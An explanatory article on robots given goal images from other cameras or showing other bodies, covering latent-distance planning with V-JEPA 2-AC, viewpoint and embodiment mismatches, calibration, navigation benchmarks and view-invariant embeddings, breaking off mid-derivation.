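# Robot goal images taken from another camera or showing another body

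## How a robot is given a goal as a picture

A goal image is a picture that shows a robot the outcome a person wants, such as a cup on a shelf or a closed drawer. The robot compares the picture with its current camera view and looks for movements that make the two more alike. A new task requires only a new picture, so nobody has to program the task or write a scoring rule for it. Robotics groups have built such systems since at least 2017.

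The goal picture usually comes from the robot's own camera and shows the robot's own arm. The pictures people already have come from other cameras or show other bodies, such as a phone photo taken from across the kitchen, a frame from a video of someone's hands, or a recording from a lab with a different make of robot. How a robot responds to one of these pictures depends on how it measures similarity between images.

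### Measuring the distance to a goal

Raw pixels are a poor measure of how closely a scene matches the goal image, because a passing shadow changes thousands of them while a screw in the wrong hole changes almost none. Current systems therefore use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. If training has gone well, images with similar content get similar embeddings. The latent distance is the gap between the embedding of the current or predicted scene and that of the goal.

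To choose how to move, the robot needs a world model as well as a distance. A world model is a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. A planner can then try out actions on the world model and pick those whose predicted outcome has the smallest latent distance to the goal.

Much later work builds on Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC or compares itself with it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained the system in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). They first trained the encoder by hiding patches of video clips and training the network to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches. This stage used more than a million hours of internet video and no robot actions. The finished encoder has about a billion parameters and turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, or about 360,000 in total.

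Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of it, using under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka tabletop arm by remote control. Each recording includes the gripper's position, orientation and opening in every frame, and an "action" is the change in those values from one frame to the next. The recordings include failed attempts, and the training used no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. Training minimised the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the predicted embedding and the actual next one. A second loss term did the same for predictions two steps ahead.

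### One planning cycle

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the predictor, $x_k$ for the current frame, $s_k$ for the current gripper state and $x_g$ for the goal image. With $z_k = E(x_k)$ and $z_g = E(x_g)$, the cost of a candidate action sequence $\hat a_{1:T}$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \| P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1 .$$

The robot scores a possible action by predicting the embedding it would lead to and measuring how far that is from the goal's embedding. The cycle then runs as follows.

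1. Encode the current frame and the goal image.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. No single action may move the gripper more than about 13 cm.
3. Predict the outcome of each candidate and compute its cost.
4. Keep the ten cheapest, refit the mean and spread of the distribution to those ten, and draw again. Do this for ten rounds.
5. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, take a new frame, and start over.

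Steps 2 to 4 are the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that works with any cost that can be computed. In these experiments the planning horizon $T$ was 1, so each plan was a single action. A cycle took 16 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

A horizon of 1 makes the planner greedy, meaning that every action has to bring the prediction closer to the picture by itself. This is enough for moving the gripper to a point in space. Picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere is harder, because the arm must first go to the cup, which may mean moving away from the goal. Assran and colleagues avoided this problem by using three goal pictures, one with the cup already in the gripper, one with the cup near its destination and one with the cup in place. The planner used the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

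They tested the system, without further training, on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid. For comparison, they ran Octo, a robot policy that also accepts goal images but learned by imitation, first from over a million recorded trajectories and then from Droid. The table gives success rates averaged over the two labs, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
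|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With only twenty trials per cell, I would not rely on differences of ten or fifteen points. The robot even succeeds more often at pick-and-place with the cup than at grasping it alone, though every pick-and-place includes a grasp. The figures may also understate how well the recipe works. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found that a bug in the official training code compared the two-step prediction with the wrong frame. When they fixed it and retrained, the planner's actions matched recorded robot actions much better than the public version's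 did.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps its predecessor's cost function and search method, but scales the predictor to 8 billion parameters, trains it on data from 12 kinds of robot, and drops the intermediate pictures. Given a single image of the final state, the largest model grasped objects with a real Franka arm in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is lower than the earlier 80%, but the planner no longer had intermediate pictures to guide it to the cup.

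This approach assumes that a smaller latent distance means real progress, which can be false even when the camera and body match perfectly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested a planner on a simulated ball in two rooms joined by a doorway. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the image looks almost like the goal image, but the ball still has a long way to travel. Using the raw latent distance, the planner solved 27 of 50 cases, and only 6 of the 25 in which the goal was in the other room. They then trained a small add-on that adjusts the embeddings so that later frames of successful runs score as closer to the goal. Success rose to 49 of 50 with the encoder and world model unchanged, which indicates that the distance measure caused most of the failures.

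Part of the problem is that the usual formulas compare the two grids cell by cell. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slot-JEPA* that when the predicted object and the goal object share no cells, moving one towards the other may hardly change the sum. Terver and colleagues also found that planning worked better with squared differences (L2) than with absolute differences (L1) in every set-up they tried.

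### The same distance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot's policy (the network that picks its actions) improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. For many tasks the only obvious reward is a 1 for success at the very end, which says nothing about how close a failed attempt came. The latent distance with a minus sign in front supplies a score at every step:

$$r_t = -\| E(x_t) - E(x_g) \|^2 .$$

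Value-implicit pre-training, an earlier method that *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) lists among its foundations, learns an embedding in which the distance to a goal image can serve as this kind of reward. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes also training the policy inside the world model, with the distance to the goal embedding as the reward. It would keep the imagined runs short and the policy near its starting point, because training could otherwise exploit errors in the world model.

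*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how well latent distances can work as rewards, although it uses no goal image. The method is to embed whole runs with a pretrained video world model, group the successful ones, and reward each failed run more the closer it is to the nearest group. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised a policy's success rate from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. However, the successful runs are the policy's own, so the method only compares runs by the same robot.

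A misleading distance probably does more lasting damage when training a policy than when planning. It can make a planner fail its current task, but switching to a better encoder fixes the problem immediately. A policy trained on that distance keeps the error in its weights until someone retrains it.

### Where the pictures come from

Standard tests use goals that suit the robot. In their tests on real-arm video, Terver and colleagues take the start and goal frames from the same recording and score the planner by how closely its actions match the arm's recorded actions. The goal is known to be reachable because the arm reached it in the recording. In simulation, their goals come from an expert policy, recorded data or the simulator itself. Zholus and colleagues record the goal on the robot by running a preset motion and placing the object by hand where the gripper can hold it.

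A goal image taken through the robot's own camera is fine for a test but nearly useless in a kitchen, because somebody must finish the task and pose the arm before taking the picture. One alternative is to replace the picture with a written instruction. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) predicts futures in the embedding space of a model that matches videos with text, so the planner can score each future against the instruction. In simulation, this method solved 87% of 288 tasks with unseen instructions and images, while ten policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 22%.

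Pictures are still useful as goals because some outcomes are easier to show than to describe, and they are plentiful if the robot can use ones taken by other cameras or showing other bodies. A person can take one with a phone in a second. There is also far more video of humans than of robots. V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on a million hours of video, while its predictor was trained on 62 hours of robot recordings. Human video also contains behaviour that robot demonstrations often leave out. In one test in *VLA-JEPA* (2026), two leading robot policies missed a grasp and never reopened the gripper, because their training data contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA, whose training included human videos with repeated grasps, opened the gripper and tried again. Recordings from other robots are another source, and laboratories have already pooled thousands of hours of them.

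### Another camera, another body

*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) notes that the encoder represents everything in view, while the target that matters fixes only a few coordinates. When a picture from another camera or of another body shows where a cup should go, the goal embedding therefore includes the cup's position, the angle of the table edge and whatever is holding the cup.

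Suppose first that only the camera differs. Someone photographs the robot's finished work from the other side of the table. Let $I(s, c)$ be the image of state $s$ from camera $c$, where the state covers the arm and the objects. The photo is $I(s^*, c')$, and $s^*$ is a state this robot can bring about. When it does so, its own camera delivers $I(s^*, c)$, and the remaining latent distance is

$$\| E(I(s^*, c)) - E(I(s^*, c')) \|_1 ,$$

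which is above zero for any encoder that registers the viewpoint. The robot has done exactly what the picture shows and the number says otherwise. If the excess were the same for every candidate action it would do no harm, because the planner only ranks candidates, but nothing guarantees that. (V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position even when start and goal share a camera.) At least the ideal remedy is clear. It is viewpoint invariance, the property that images of one scene from different cameras get nearly the same embedding.

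Now leave the camera where it is and change the body. The goal shows a human hand around a mug. No pose of a two-finger gripper looks like that. Call the set of all states this robot can bring about its reachable set, $R$. Unless the encoder discards the hand,

$$\min_{s \in R} \| E(I(s, c)) - z_g \|_1 > 0 .$$

This minimum is the residual distance, and the planner keeps reducing whatever differences it can, including those in the fingers. Roboticists call the difference between the body in the picture and the body that must act the embodiment gap. It also covers motion, because a hand can do things with a mug that a gripper cannot. Viewpoint invariance does not help with any of this, so someone has to decide which features of the picture the robot should reproduce and which it can ignore.

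A frame from a human video is normally taken from another camera and shows a human hand instead of the robot, so when a robot fails on such a frame, the failure alone does not show which difference caused it. Experiments that change one and hold the other fixed are more informative.

Researchers on imitation studied the problem of differing bodies long before anyone planned with embeddings. They call it the correspondence problem, which is also the title of *The Correspondence Problem* (2002), a chapter in a book on imitation in animals and machines. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe it informally in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. An imitator watches a demonstrator pass through a series of subgoals and must find actions that take its own, possibly dissimilar, body through corresponding subgoals. It can be hard to decide what corresponds. Two arms with different numbers of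 joints have no simple one-to-one matching of movements. Dolphins that imitate their trainers raise their tails when the trainer raises her legs, which seems right, though the match doesn't follow from anatomy. Even between two humans the match is ambiguous, since a person copying someone opposite who raises her left arm could raise either the left or the right.

Their formal version makes the choice explicit. Split the model's behaviour into $k$ stretches of action $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that lead to states $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The imitator, starting from a corresponding state, looks for actions $s_i$ leading to states $x_i$ that minimise

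$$\sum_i d\big((y_i, t_i), (x_i, s_i)\big),$$

where $d$ measures dissimilarity. A $d$ that looks only at actions yields mimicry. With $k = 1$ only the end result counts, and if $d$ also ignores actions, the problem has the same form as planning towards a goal image, with the latent distance as $d$.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn insist that no measure $d$ is correct in itself, because whether a match is good depends on the observer who judges it. V-JEPA 2-AC's measure of how closely a gripper holding a mug resembles a hand holding one is a by-product of training a network to fill in hidden patches of internet video, so nobody chose it by judging which matches are good.

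## What goes wrong when the camera moves

A misplaced camera can spoil planning in two ways. A direction error occurs when the robot's live camera is somewhere its training data did not cover, and the world model gets the direction of movements wrong. For example, it predicts that a command will carry the gripper towards the cup, but the gripper goes off at an angle. This can happen even when the goal image comes from the same camera. A view mismatch occurs when the live camera is in a position the training data covered, but the goal image comes from a different camera. The world model may then predict every movement correctly while the planner aims for the wrong outcome, because the view with the smallest latent distance to the goal image may not show the finished task.

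A robot can face both problems at once, for instance when its owner remounts its camera and then gives it a phone photo as the goal. The two problems need different fixes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Measuring the direction error

V-JEPA 2-AC describes an action by how far the gripper moves along axes fixed to the robot's base, while the image shows the same movement relative to the camera. To predict the next image, the predictor needs the angle between the camera and the base, but this angle is not one of its inputs. It has to estimate the angle from whatever cues the image contains, or default to the angle that was typical in training.

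Assran and colleagues tested the effect of camera position by moving the camera around the table. They gave its position as an angle, with 0 degrees at the robot's base and 90 degrees to the left of it. Since they had trained on Droid's left-hand camera, they tested positions between roughly 35 and 85 degrees. At each position, the robot made 201 steps of random movement in the horizontal plane. For every pair of neighbouring frames, they treated the later frame as the goal and searched for the single action with the lowest planning cost. With an accurate world model, this search would recover the robot's actual movement. Both frames came from the same camera, so view mismatch could not affect the outcome.

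Each camera position thus gave 200 inferred movements and 200 real ones. Put the inferred movements into a matrix $A$ and the real ones into $B$, each with 200 rows and a column each for $x$ and $y$. Then

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W \in \mathbb{R}^{2\times 2}} \| AW - B \|_2$$

is the linear correction that best turns inferred movements into real ones. For a perfect model it would be the identity matrix. In the experiment it came out close to a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, was about 1.5, where a rotation has 1. Assran and colleagues therefore took the nearest rotation. With the singular value decomposition $W^\star = U\Sigma V^\top$, this is

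$$\overline{W}^\star = UV^\top = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix},$$

and $\theta$ is the direction error.

V-JEPA 2-AC's error was an almost linear function of the camera angle. A predictor that always used one typical camera angle would also be off by one more degree for each degree the camera moved away from it, so V-JEPA 2-AC seems to behave at least partly like such a predictor.

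The rotation is only an approximation. A stretch ratio of 1.5 can by itself turn a direction by up to about 11.5 degrees, which a pure rotation cannot undo. Assran and colleagues also report a mean absolute prediction error of about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. They take this as a sign that the error is systematic, but if 1.6 cm is the error left after the linear fit, it is still about a third of a typical movement.

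There is a geometric reason to expect a rotation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, write the position of a point relative to the robot's base as $p_b = R\,p_c + \tau$, where $p_c$ is its position relative to the camera, $R$ the camera's rotation and $\tau$ the camera's location. A movement is a difference between two positions, so

$$\Delta p_b = (R\,p_c^{(1)} + \tau) - (R\,p_c^{(0)} + \tau) = R\,\Delta p_c .$$

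If a camera slides sideways without turning, the directions of movements relative to it stay the same, because its location cancels out. But a camera that moves around the table while facing its centre turns continuously, so those directions change.

### What a wrong direction costs

Suppose the gripper is a distance $d$ from its goal and takes a step of length $s$ in a direction that is off by $\theta$. The remaining distance is

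$$d' = \sqrt{d^2 + s^2 - 2ds\cos\theta}.$$

The table applies this to a goal 20 cm away and a step of 5 cm. The last column is for a planner that continually corrects its aim but always with the same error, so its path is a spiral of length $d/\cos\theta$.

| Direction error | Distance left after one 5 cm step | Length of the whole path in very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.0 cm | 20 cm |
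| 30° | 15.9 cm | 23 cm |
| 60° | 18.0 cm | 40 cm |
| 90° | 20.6 cm | never arrives |

A direction error of 30 degrees lengthens the robot's path only slightly, because the planner takes a new frame after every step and aims again. At 60 degrees the robot travels twice as far as it would with no error, and at 90 degrees it circles the goal or drifts away from it. A step of length $s$ brings the gripper closer only if $s < 2d\cos\theta$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $\theta$ is the error. With an error of 60 degrees, 5 cm steps stop helping once the gripper is 5 cm from the goal, and it has to take shorter ones.

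This fits what Assran and colleagues saw in their reaching tests. The arm always came within 4 cm of the goal, and the distance shrank at every step, though by less than it could have. A reaching test doesn't penalise a curved path, but in a grasp, a gripper that swings in from the side may knock the cup over.

Before those tests, Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand, then used for every task the one that had worked best. V-JEPA 2-AC's success rates therefore apply to a well-chosen camera position, and nobody knows how far they would fall at a poor one.

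### Correcting the direction

Training on more cameras does not necessarily solve the problem. Droid's recordings include left-hand and right-hand cameras, but when Assran and colleagues trained on both without giving the predictor the cameras' positions, performance got worse. A likely reason is that the same command moves the gripper in different directions in the two images, and a predictor that cannot distinguish the cameras has to compromise between those directions.

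Assran and colleagues propose a calibration instead. After someone moves the camera, the robot makes random movements, computes $W^\star$ from them, and from then on multiplies every planned movement by the rotation nearest to $W^\star$ before sending it to the motors. Multiplying by $W^\star$ itself would also remove the uneven stretching. The calibration requires no labeling, because the robot already records its own movements. The researchers did not use this calibration in their experiments, so its effect on success rates is unknown. Their analysis also covers only horizontal movements.

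Results from another kind of robot policy suggest how much such a correction could achieve. π0 is a widely used policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained it on a single viewpoint in RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded in 65.3% of trials from that viewpoint and in 6.3% after they rotated the camera by 15 degrees. In their remedy, CamVLA, the network outputs the movement as seen from the camera and an estimate of the camera's position and rotation. The fixed formula derived above then converts the movement into the robot's axes.

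Both versions were trained on five camera positions, with a real Franka arm and five household tasks. The success rates are averages over three test cameras.

| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% |

CamVLA is better at every angle, but it is already about 16 points better with the camera in its usual place, and it still loses most of its successes by 15 degrees. Part of the loss comes from poor estimates of the camera's rotation, which were off by an average of 9.4 degrees at 15 degrees. In simulation, Li, Jiang and colleagues removed this error by supplying the exact camera pose. Success at unseen viewpoints was then 52.3% when the training cameras were 15 degrees apart, and 26.3% when they were 45 degrees apart. Since directions were converted perfectly in both cases, the remaining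 decline must come from the images, which look less familiar from an angle far from any training camera. Calibrating V-JEPA 2-AC would probably have the same limit, since rotating the commands doesn't improve the embeddings.

### When the goal image comes from another camera

Calibrating the arm does not correct a view mismatch. The mismatch makes the planner choose the wrong outcome, and calibration only changes the commands after that choice, so even a perfectly calibrated arm would produce the wrong outcome.

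Suppose two cameras face the same way, with the goal camera a distance $b$ to the right of the live one. A cup at sideways position $X$ and depth $Z$ appears at a horizontal image position proportional to $X/Z$ in the live view and to $(X-b)/Z$ in the goal photo. If the robot moves the cup sideways until its position in the live view matches its position in the photo, the cup ends up at $X-b$. With the cameras 10 cm apart, that is 10 cm from where the photo shows it. Turning a camera can cause a larger error than sliding it. For a cup 1 m away near the centre of the image, a 10-degree turn has about the same effect as an 18 cm shift.

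The rest of the scene does little to prevent this error. V-JEPA 2-AC may compare a cell that shows the table's corner in the photo with one that now shows the floor, but most such differences stay the same whatever the robot does. The ranking of actions therefore depends on the cells that the robot can change, and those match best when the cup and the gripper cover the same cells as in the photo.

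Real embeddings should lessen this, because each cell also carries information about its surroundings. If the cup stands next to a plate in the photo, a cup next to the plate in the live view may score well even though it lies in other cells. Only experiments can show how strong this effect is. Assran and colleagues, Terver and colleagues and Zholus and colleagues all took their goal images with the robot's own camera, so their results do not show how far the minimum moves when the goal camera moves. The closest direct measurements come from robots that drive.

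### Goal photos in navigation

In image-goal navigation, a robot receives a photo taken somewhere in a building and has to go there. Early versions of the task used photos that matched the robot's own camera. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) argued in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* that this was too rigid for photos supplied by users, and that photos from random spots can be ambiguous because many show little more than a wall. In their version the photo centres on one particular object, and its camera settings are independent of the robot's.

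In a follow-up, *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023), the robot's camera is 1.31 m above the floor and has a narrow horizontal field of view of 42 degrees, while the goal camera varies in height, viewing angle, distance to the object and field of view.

These tasks establish the problem, but measuring how much mismatch hurts performance requires testing the same robots with matched and unmatched photos. In *RSRNav*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in simulated homes. They trained navigation policies only on goal photos from a camera identical to the robot's, then tested them in unseen homes with matched photos and two kinds of unmatched photo. The "user" photos were taken from heights between 0.8 and 1.5 m, with the camera tilted up or down by at most 5 degrees and a field of view between 60 and 120 degrees. The "extreme" photos differed only in allowing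 tilts of up to 45 degrees. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of the goal in at most 500 steps.

| Policy | Matching camera | User photos | Extreme photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZER | 29.2% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| FGPrompt | 90.4% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| RSRNav | 91.1% | 83.2% | 40.2% |

The user photos change height, tilt and field of view together, so the drop from the first column to the second can't be attributed to any one of them. Only the tilt changes between the second and third columns, and that change alone made the two better policies drop by more than 40 points each. Robots that did reach the goal also took longer routes. For RSRNav, a score that combines success with path efficiency fell from 69.5% to 56.6% on user photos and to 22.8% on extreme ones.

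RSRNav's smaller losses probably have to do with how it compares images. It computes the similarity between every cell of the goal photo and every cell of the current view,

$$C(i,j) = \langle F_g(i), F_t(j) \rangle ,$$

where $F_g(i)$ is the feature vector of goal cell $i$ and $F_t(j)$ that of current cell $j$. An object can thus match even if it appears in another part of the image, and the pattern of matches shows which way to turn. In a separate test with matching cameras, Qin and colleagues compared this with a version that only compared cells in the same position. Success was 79.4% with all pairs and 53.6% with corresponding cells alone. The cost in V-JEPA 2-AC is of the second type.

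The percentages will not carry over to a robot arm. A one-metre tolerance, which is generous for navigation, is far too loose for placing a cup. These navigation policies were also trained by reinforcement learning to respond to a photo, whereas a latent planner only minimises a distance. A driving robot can often remove the mismatch by going to where the photographer stood. A camera bolted to a table cannot do that, and *SplatSearch* (2025) points out that mobile robots often cannot either, for example when the photo was taken looking down from near the ceiling.

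*AnyImageNav* (2026) explicitly targets the position from which the goal photo was taken. As the robot drives around, it scores how relevant its current view is to the photo. Once the score is high enough, a geometry model tries to match the photo to recently remembered views and work out the camera's position and orientation. If the match is reliable, the system repeats the calculation with more remembered views, then drives to the estimated pose, refining the estimate on the way. The robot needs depth measurements and a record of its own position.

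A fixed arm could instead use the recovered camera pose to work out where the cup stands on the table, without having to look from the same spot. Training an embedding to ignore the camera, or redrawing the photo from the robot's viewpoint, would address the same problem.

### Two goal images

Another way to make planning less dependent on one camera is to use two. Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *DUET-DINO*, combine a camera beside the table with one on the robot's wrist, and give the planner a goal image for each. A frozen image encoder, DINOv3, turns both current views into embeddings. A layer of cross-attention lets each embedding draw on the other, so the side view can supply the position of an object that is outside the wrist view. Two predictors then forecast the two views. The cost of a candidate plan is

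$$J = \frac{\ell^{\text{side}} + \ell^{\text{wrist}}}{(\ell^{\text{side}} + \ell^{\text{wrist}})_0},$$

where each $\ell$ is the L1 distance between a predicted view and its goal image, and the denominator is the same sum for a plan in which the robot does nothing.

The wrist camera should help against direction errors in particular. It turns with the gripper, so the angle between them never changes, even when the side camera moves. The predictor also receives the gripper's orientation as an input.

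Nilavadi and colleagues tested the system in simulation. In the reach task, run 100 times with ten objects, the gripper had to come within 5 cm of the goal position. Angled reach, run 40 times, also required the gripper to be within 12 degrees of the right orientation. In the lift task, the robot had to reach, grasp and then raise an object, with looser tolerances.

| Planner | Reach | Angled reach | Lift |
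|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, public version | 55% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Wrist camera only | 79% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Two separately trained predictors | 78% | 55% | 57.5% |
| DUET-DINO | 92% | 72.5% | 60% |

Most of the gain over V-JEPA 2-AC in reaching appears with the wrist camera alone. Cross-attention layers add to this gain; without them, DUET-DINO reached 81% on the first task and 42.5% on the second. For lifting, two separate predictors do nearly as well.

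V-JEPA 2-AC trained on left-hand views, but these tests used a camera on the right, which may have caused a direction error. The change of camera is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Nilavadi and colleagues also trained two side-view planners on the right-hand camera, and those reached the goal in only 20% and 18% of runs.

On a real arm, DUET-DINO completed 8 of 30 angled reaches (26.7%), compared with 5 for the separate predictors and 1 for the wrist camera alone. The success rate fell partly because slow computation limited the planner to one round of search instead of two, with fewer candidates.

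In a further test, Nilavadi and colleagues deliberately moved the side camera in 30 runs of reaching for a banana, shifting it by up to 20 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically and turning it by up to 11.5 degrees about each axis. DUET-DINO succeeded in 66.7% of runs, exactly as often as the two separate predictors. Both planners that used only the side camera failed every time. They may have been unable to reach the banana even with the camera in its normal place, because they had rarely succeeded in the ordinary reach task, and then mainly with objects close to the arm's starting position. Nilavadi and colleagues also don't say whether they retook the goal image after moving the camera. If they didn't, the test includes a view mismatch as well as direction errors.

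For everyday goal photos, the pair of images is a step backwards, because a phone photo has no counterpart to the wrist image.

### Scenes in three dimensions

Two cameras project the same scene onto different image cells, but a robot can store the scene in cells of space instead. *Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cubes. About 8,000 of the cubes contain something, and each of these holds eight numbers that describe the local shape and colour.

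Building the grid takes several depth cameras with known positions and orientations. The system turns every pixel into a point in space and sorts the points into cubes. It then averages the image features from the different cameras in each cube and compresses the result. A cup therefore lands in the same cubes whichever camera sees it. Two networks use the current grid and a written instruction to predict the next grid. The first predicts which cubes will be occupied, and the second fills in their features. A third module works out the arm movements that lead from the current grid to the predicted one.

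Li, Wu and colleagues tested this method against camera changes by rotating the cameras horizontally in a simulated cube-stacking task, without retraining. They compared it with the imitation methods Diffusion Policy, which works from images, and 3D Diffusion Policy, which works from points in space.

| Method | Normal view | Turned 5° | Turned 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured 4D model | 84% | 85% | 83% |
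| Diffusion Policy | 56% | 43% | 25% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 47% | 49% | 45% |

The success rates of the structured model and 3D Diffusion Policy barely change, even though 3D Diffusion Policy does not predict future scenes. (Its success rate is low because it ignores colour and cannot tell the cubes apart.) The robustness therefore seems to come mostly from placing points in a common space, rather than from the learned prediction. It also depends on knowing where the cameras are. If someone knocked a camera by 10 degrees and the robot's software still used the old position, it would place the cup in the wrong cubes.

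Goals in this system are written instructions, so the experiment concerns the live cameras and doesn't test goal images taken from a different view. Still, a three-dimensional grid is a natural place to compare a goal photo with the current state, because the comparison no longer depends on the camera once both are in the grid. Placing the photo there is difficult because a phone picture usually has no depth data or camera position, and it shows only one side of everything. The software would have to estimate the missing information, and every error would shift the goal. Li, Wu and colleagues name weaker inputs as a direction for future work.

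### Marking the target in another view

Pointing at an object in a photo makes most of the comparison unnecessary. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for the video game Minecraft that takes its instructions this way. The user selects a view in which the target is visible, marks the target's outline, and chooses a type of interaction, such as approaching, breaking or using it. The agent, which may be looking from somewhere else, has to find the object in its own view and act on it with mouse and keyboard commands.

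Formally, the agent learns a policy

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, o_g, m_g, c_g),$$

where $a_t$ is the next action, $o_{1:t}$ the agent's own frames so far, $o_g$ the user's view, $m_g$ the mask that marks the target and $c_g$ the interaction type. A frozen encoder divides each view into 196 patches. The network attaches the mask to the patches of the user's view and passes all 392 patches through a transformer, in which any patch can attend to any other. It can therefore match a house on the left of one view with the same house on the right of the other. A second transformer, with a memory of 128 frames, keeps track of the target while it is out of sight.

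The training data came from recordings of people playing freely. For each interaction with an object, a segmentation model traced that object back through the earlier frames. Since every frame in the clip has the same target, any of them can serve as the user's view while the agent learns to copy the player's actions.

Copying alone did not teach the agent to relate the two views well. Cai and colleagues also trained it to predict whether the target is currently visible and where the target's centre lies in the agent's own view. Averaged over three game tasks, success was 65% with copying alone, 71% with visibility prediction added and 94% with both predictions. The large gain from adding location prediction suggests that locating the target is the important skill, and that action data alone provide too weak a signal for learning it.

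ROCKET-2 also ran three to six times faster than its predecessor, which needed a new mask for almost every frame, and in most cases it matched or beat the predecessor's best success rate. In this benchmark, the marked view was one of the agent's own earlier frames, which the test program updated every so often, so the results show that the agent can keep track of a target while its own camera moves. The evidence for views from a separate human camera consists of case studies, such as one in which the agent found a hay bale hidden from its view behind a house.

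Cai and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. On long approaches to distant targets, the predicted position gradually drifts off the object because the agent has to rely on more frames than it saw together in training. When the two views differ a lot, the agent sometimes stops one step short of the target; replacing the user's view with the agent's current one helps. The original version's jittery movements also spoiled precise actions such as placing blocks, but this improved when the network also received its previous actions.

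In a later paper from the same group, *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) found that the agent trained by imitation succeeded only when its first view and the user's view were nearly the same. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 generated tasks with varied viewpoints and targets up to about 60 blocks from the start. Its average success rate rose from 7% to 28%. In separate tests where the target was not visible at the start, the improved agent succeeded 48% of the time, while most of the other agents never succeeded.

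Cai and colleagues also used the agent to control a small wheeled robot without further training. Practice in the game raised its success at finding a ball by up to 41%, even though the game looks nothing like a real room. The robot still hit obstacles at times and often failed when the target was at medium or long range, which they attribute to the difference in visual texture.

Marking a target solves only part of the problem of goal images. In ROCKET-2, the user marks an object in a view of the world as it is, and the interaction type supplies the rest of the instruction. A goal image shows the desired result, with the cup already on the shelf. To specify that result by marking, a person could mark the cup in one view and the empty place on the shelf in another. The planner would then have two positions to bring together, and the table edge, lighting and camera angle would no longer count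 towards the distance.

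## Training an embedding to ignore the camera

If an encoder gave every picture of a scene the same embedding, whichever camera took it, a robot could use a phone photo as a goal image without anyone marking the target or working out where the phone was. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues showed in *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) how to train an encoder towards this ideal with unlabelled video.

The method needs two cameras that film the same action. Training pulls together the embeddings of frames taken at the same instant, since they show the same state of the world even though they look different. It also separates the embeddings of frames that one camera takes a moment apart, which look almost the same but show different states.

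### The triplet loss

Each training step uses three frames. The anchor $x_a$ comes from one camera, the positive $x_p$ from the other camera at the same instant, and the negative $x_n$ from a nearby moment in the same recording. The encoder $E$ should satisfy

$$\|E(x_a) - E(x_p)\|^2 + m < \|E(x_a) - E(x_n)\|^2 ,$$

where $m$ is a margin, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2. Whenever the inequality fails, the loss is the amount by which it fails:

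$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|E(x_a) - E(x_p)\|^2 + m - \|E(x_a) - E(x_n)\|^2\big).$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first happens to track how full a cup is, and the second depends on which camera took the picture.

| Frame | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: camera 1, cup half full | (0.5, 0.0) | (0.5, 0.0) |
| Positive: camera 2, same instant | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.1) |
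| Negative: camera 1, a moment later, cup fuller | (0.7, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.0) |

Before training, the squared distance is 0.64 to the positive and 0.04 to the negative, so the loss is 0.64 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.80. Changing the camera changes the embedding much more than pouring does. After training, the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.25. The inequality holds because 0.01 + 0.2 is less than 0.25, so the loss is zero.

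### What the embedding keeps and drops

A simple model shows what happens to other features. Suppose the embedding is a sum of three parts,

$$E(x) = Aw + Bb + Cv .$$

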